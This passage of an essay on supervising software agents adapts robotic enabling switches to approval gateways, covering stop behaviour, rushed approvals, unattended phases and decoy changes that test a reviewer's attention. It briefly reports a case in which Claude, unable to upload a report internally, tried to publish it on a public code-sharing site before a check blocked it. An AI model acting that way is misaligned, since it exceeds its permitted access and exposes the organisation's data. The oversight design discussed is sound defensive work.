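The third position stops the machine when a frightened technician clenches her hand. A wrong payment doesn't threaten the supervisor's body, so there is no reason to expect her hand to move in a particular way. When Yue saw her emails disappearing, she typed messages. Somebody else might click wildly or stare at the screen. A key that also stopped the agent when pressed hard would protect against a reaction that nobody has observed in this setting, and it would add a part that can fail. An agent that moves a machine near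 a person is an exception, but that person needs an ordinary enabling device anyway.

After a hard squeeze into the third position, a robot's switch can't permit motion again until the operator has released it completely. Software needs a similar rule, because a person clicking in alarm may hit "approve" on a request that was already open. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore requires a stop to withdraw every open approval request, so that a later answer has no effect. The gateway should also ignore clicks in the first half second after a prompt appears, since the person was probably aiming at something else.

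A designer could also make the agent stop when approvals come too quickly. Ten approvals in five seconds are good evidence that nobody has read the requests. This would catch habitual approval but not panic, and people could get round it by waiting a moment before each click.

### Holding the key for ten minutes

The most serious objection to using an enabling device with a software agent is that some tasks take hours. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a user who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m., and in the morning he found three finished code changes. An enabling device would have required him to hold a key for those seven hours, in which he could have written some of the code himself.

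A production robot welds behind its fence without anyone holding an enabling device, and a technician needs the device only while she is inside. Similarly, an agent can work unattended as long as it can't do anything irreversible, and a person can hold the enabling control during the short phase in which it does. Anthropic has made automatic checks the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

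Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database. Overnight it writes the program and tests it on a copy, with no access to the live system. In the morning an engineer reads the plan. This review is probably the most valuable part of the supervision, because Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. She then switches the gateway to a manual mode that the agent can't select, and holds the key for ten minutes while the agent makes 120 changes, one every 5 s. The screen shows the number of records before and after each change instead of the command. Each change is an atomic transaction, so she can let go at any moment without leaving one half finished.

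The arrangement depends on limiting what the agent can reach while unattended. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automatic check blocked the attempt. An agent with no access to the live database could still try to publish a report this way overnight, so the unattended phase also needs restricted network access.

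Ten minutes may also be too long. Anthropic's testers rejected only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, and the engineer has 120 changes to watch. Larger groups of changes with a clear summary would give her fewer things to check. The gateway could also occasionally display a false change that it never carries out, and pause the agent if she doesn't let go. That would test her attention, which a robot's enabling switch can't do. But the false changes would have to be frequent. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.
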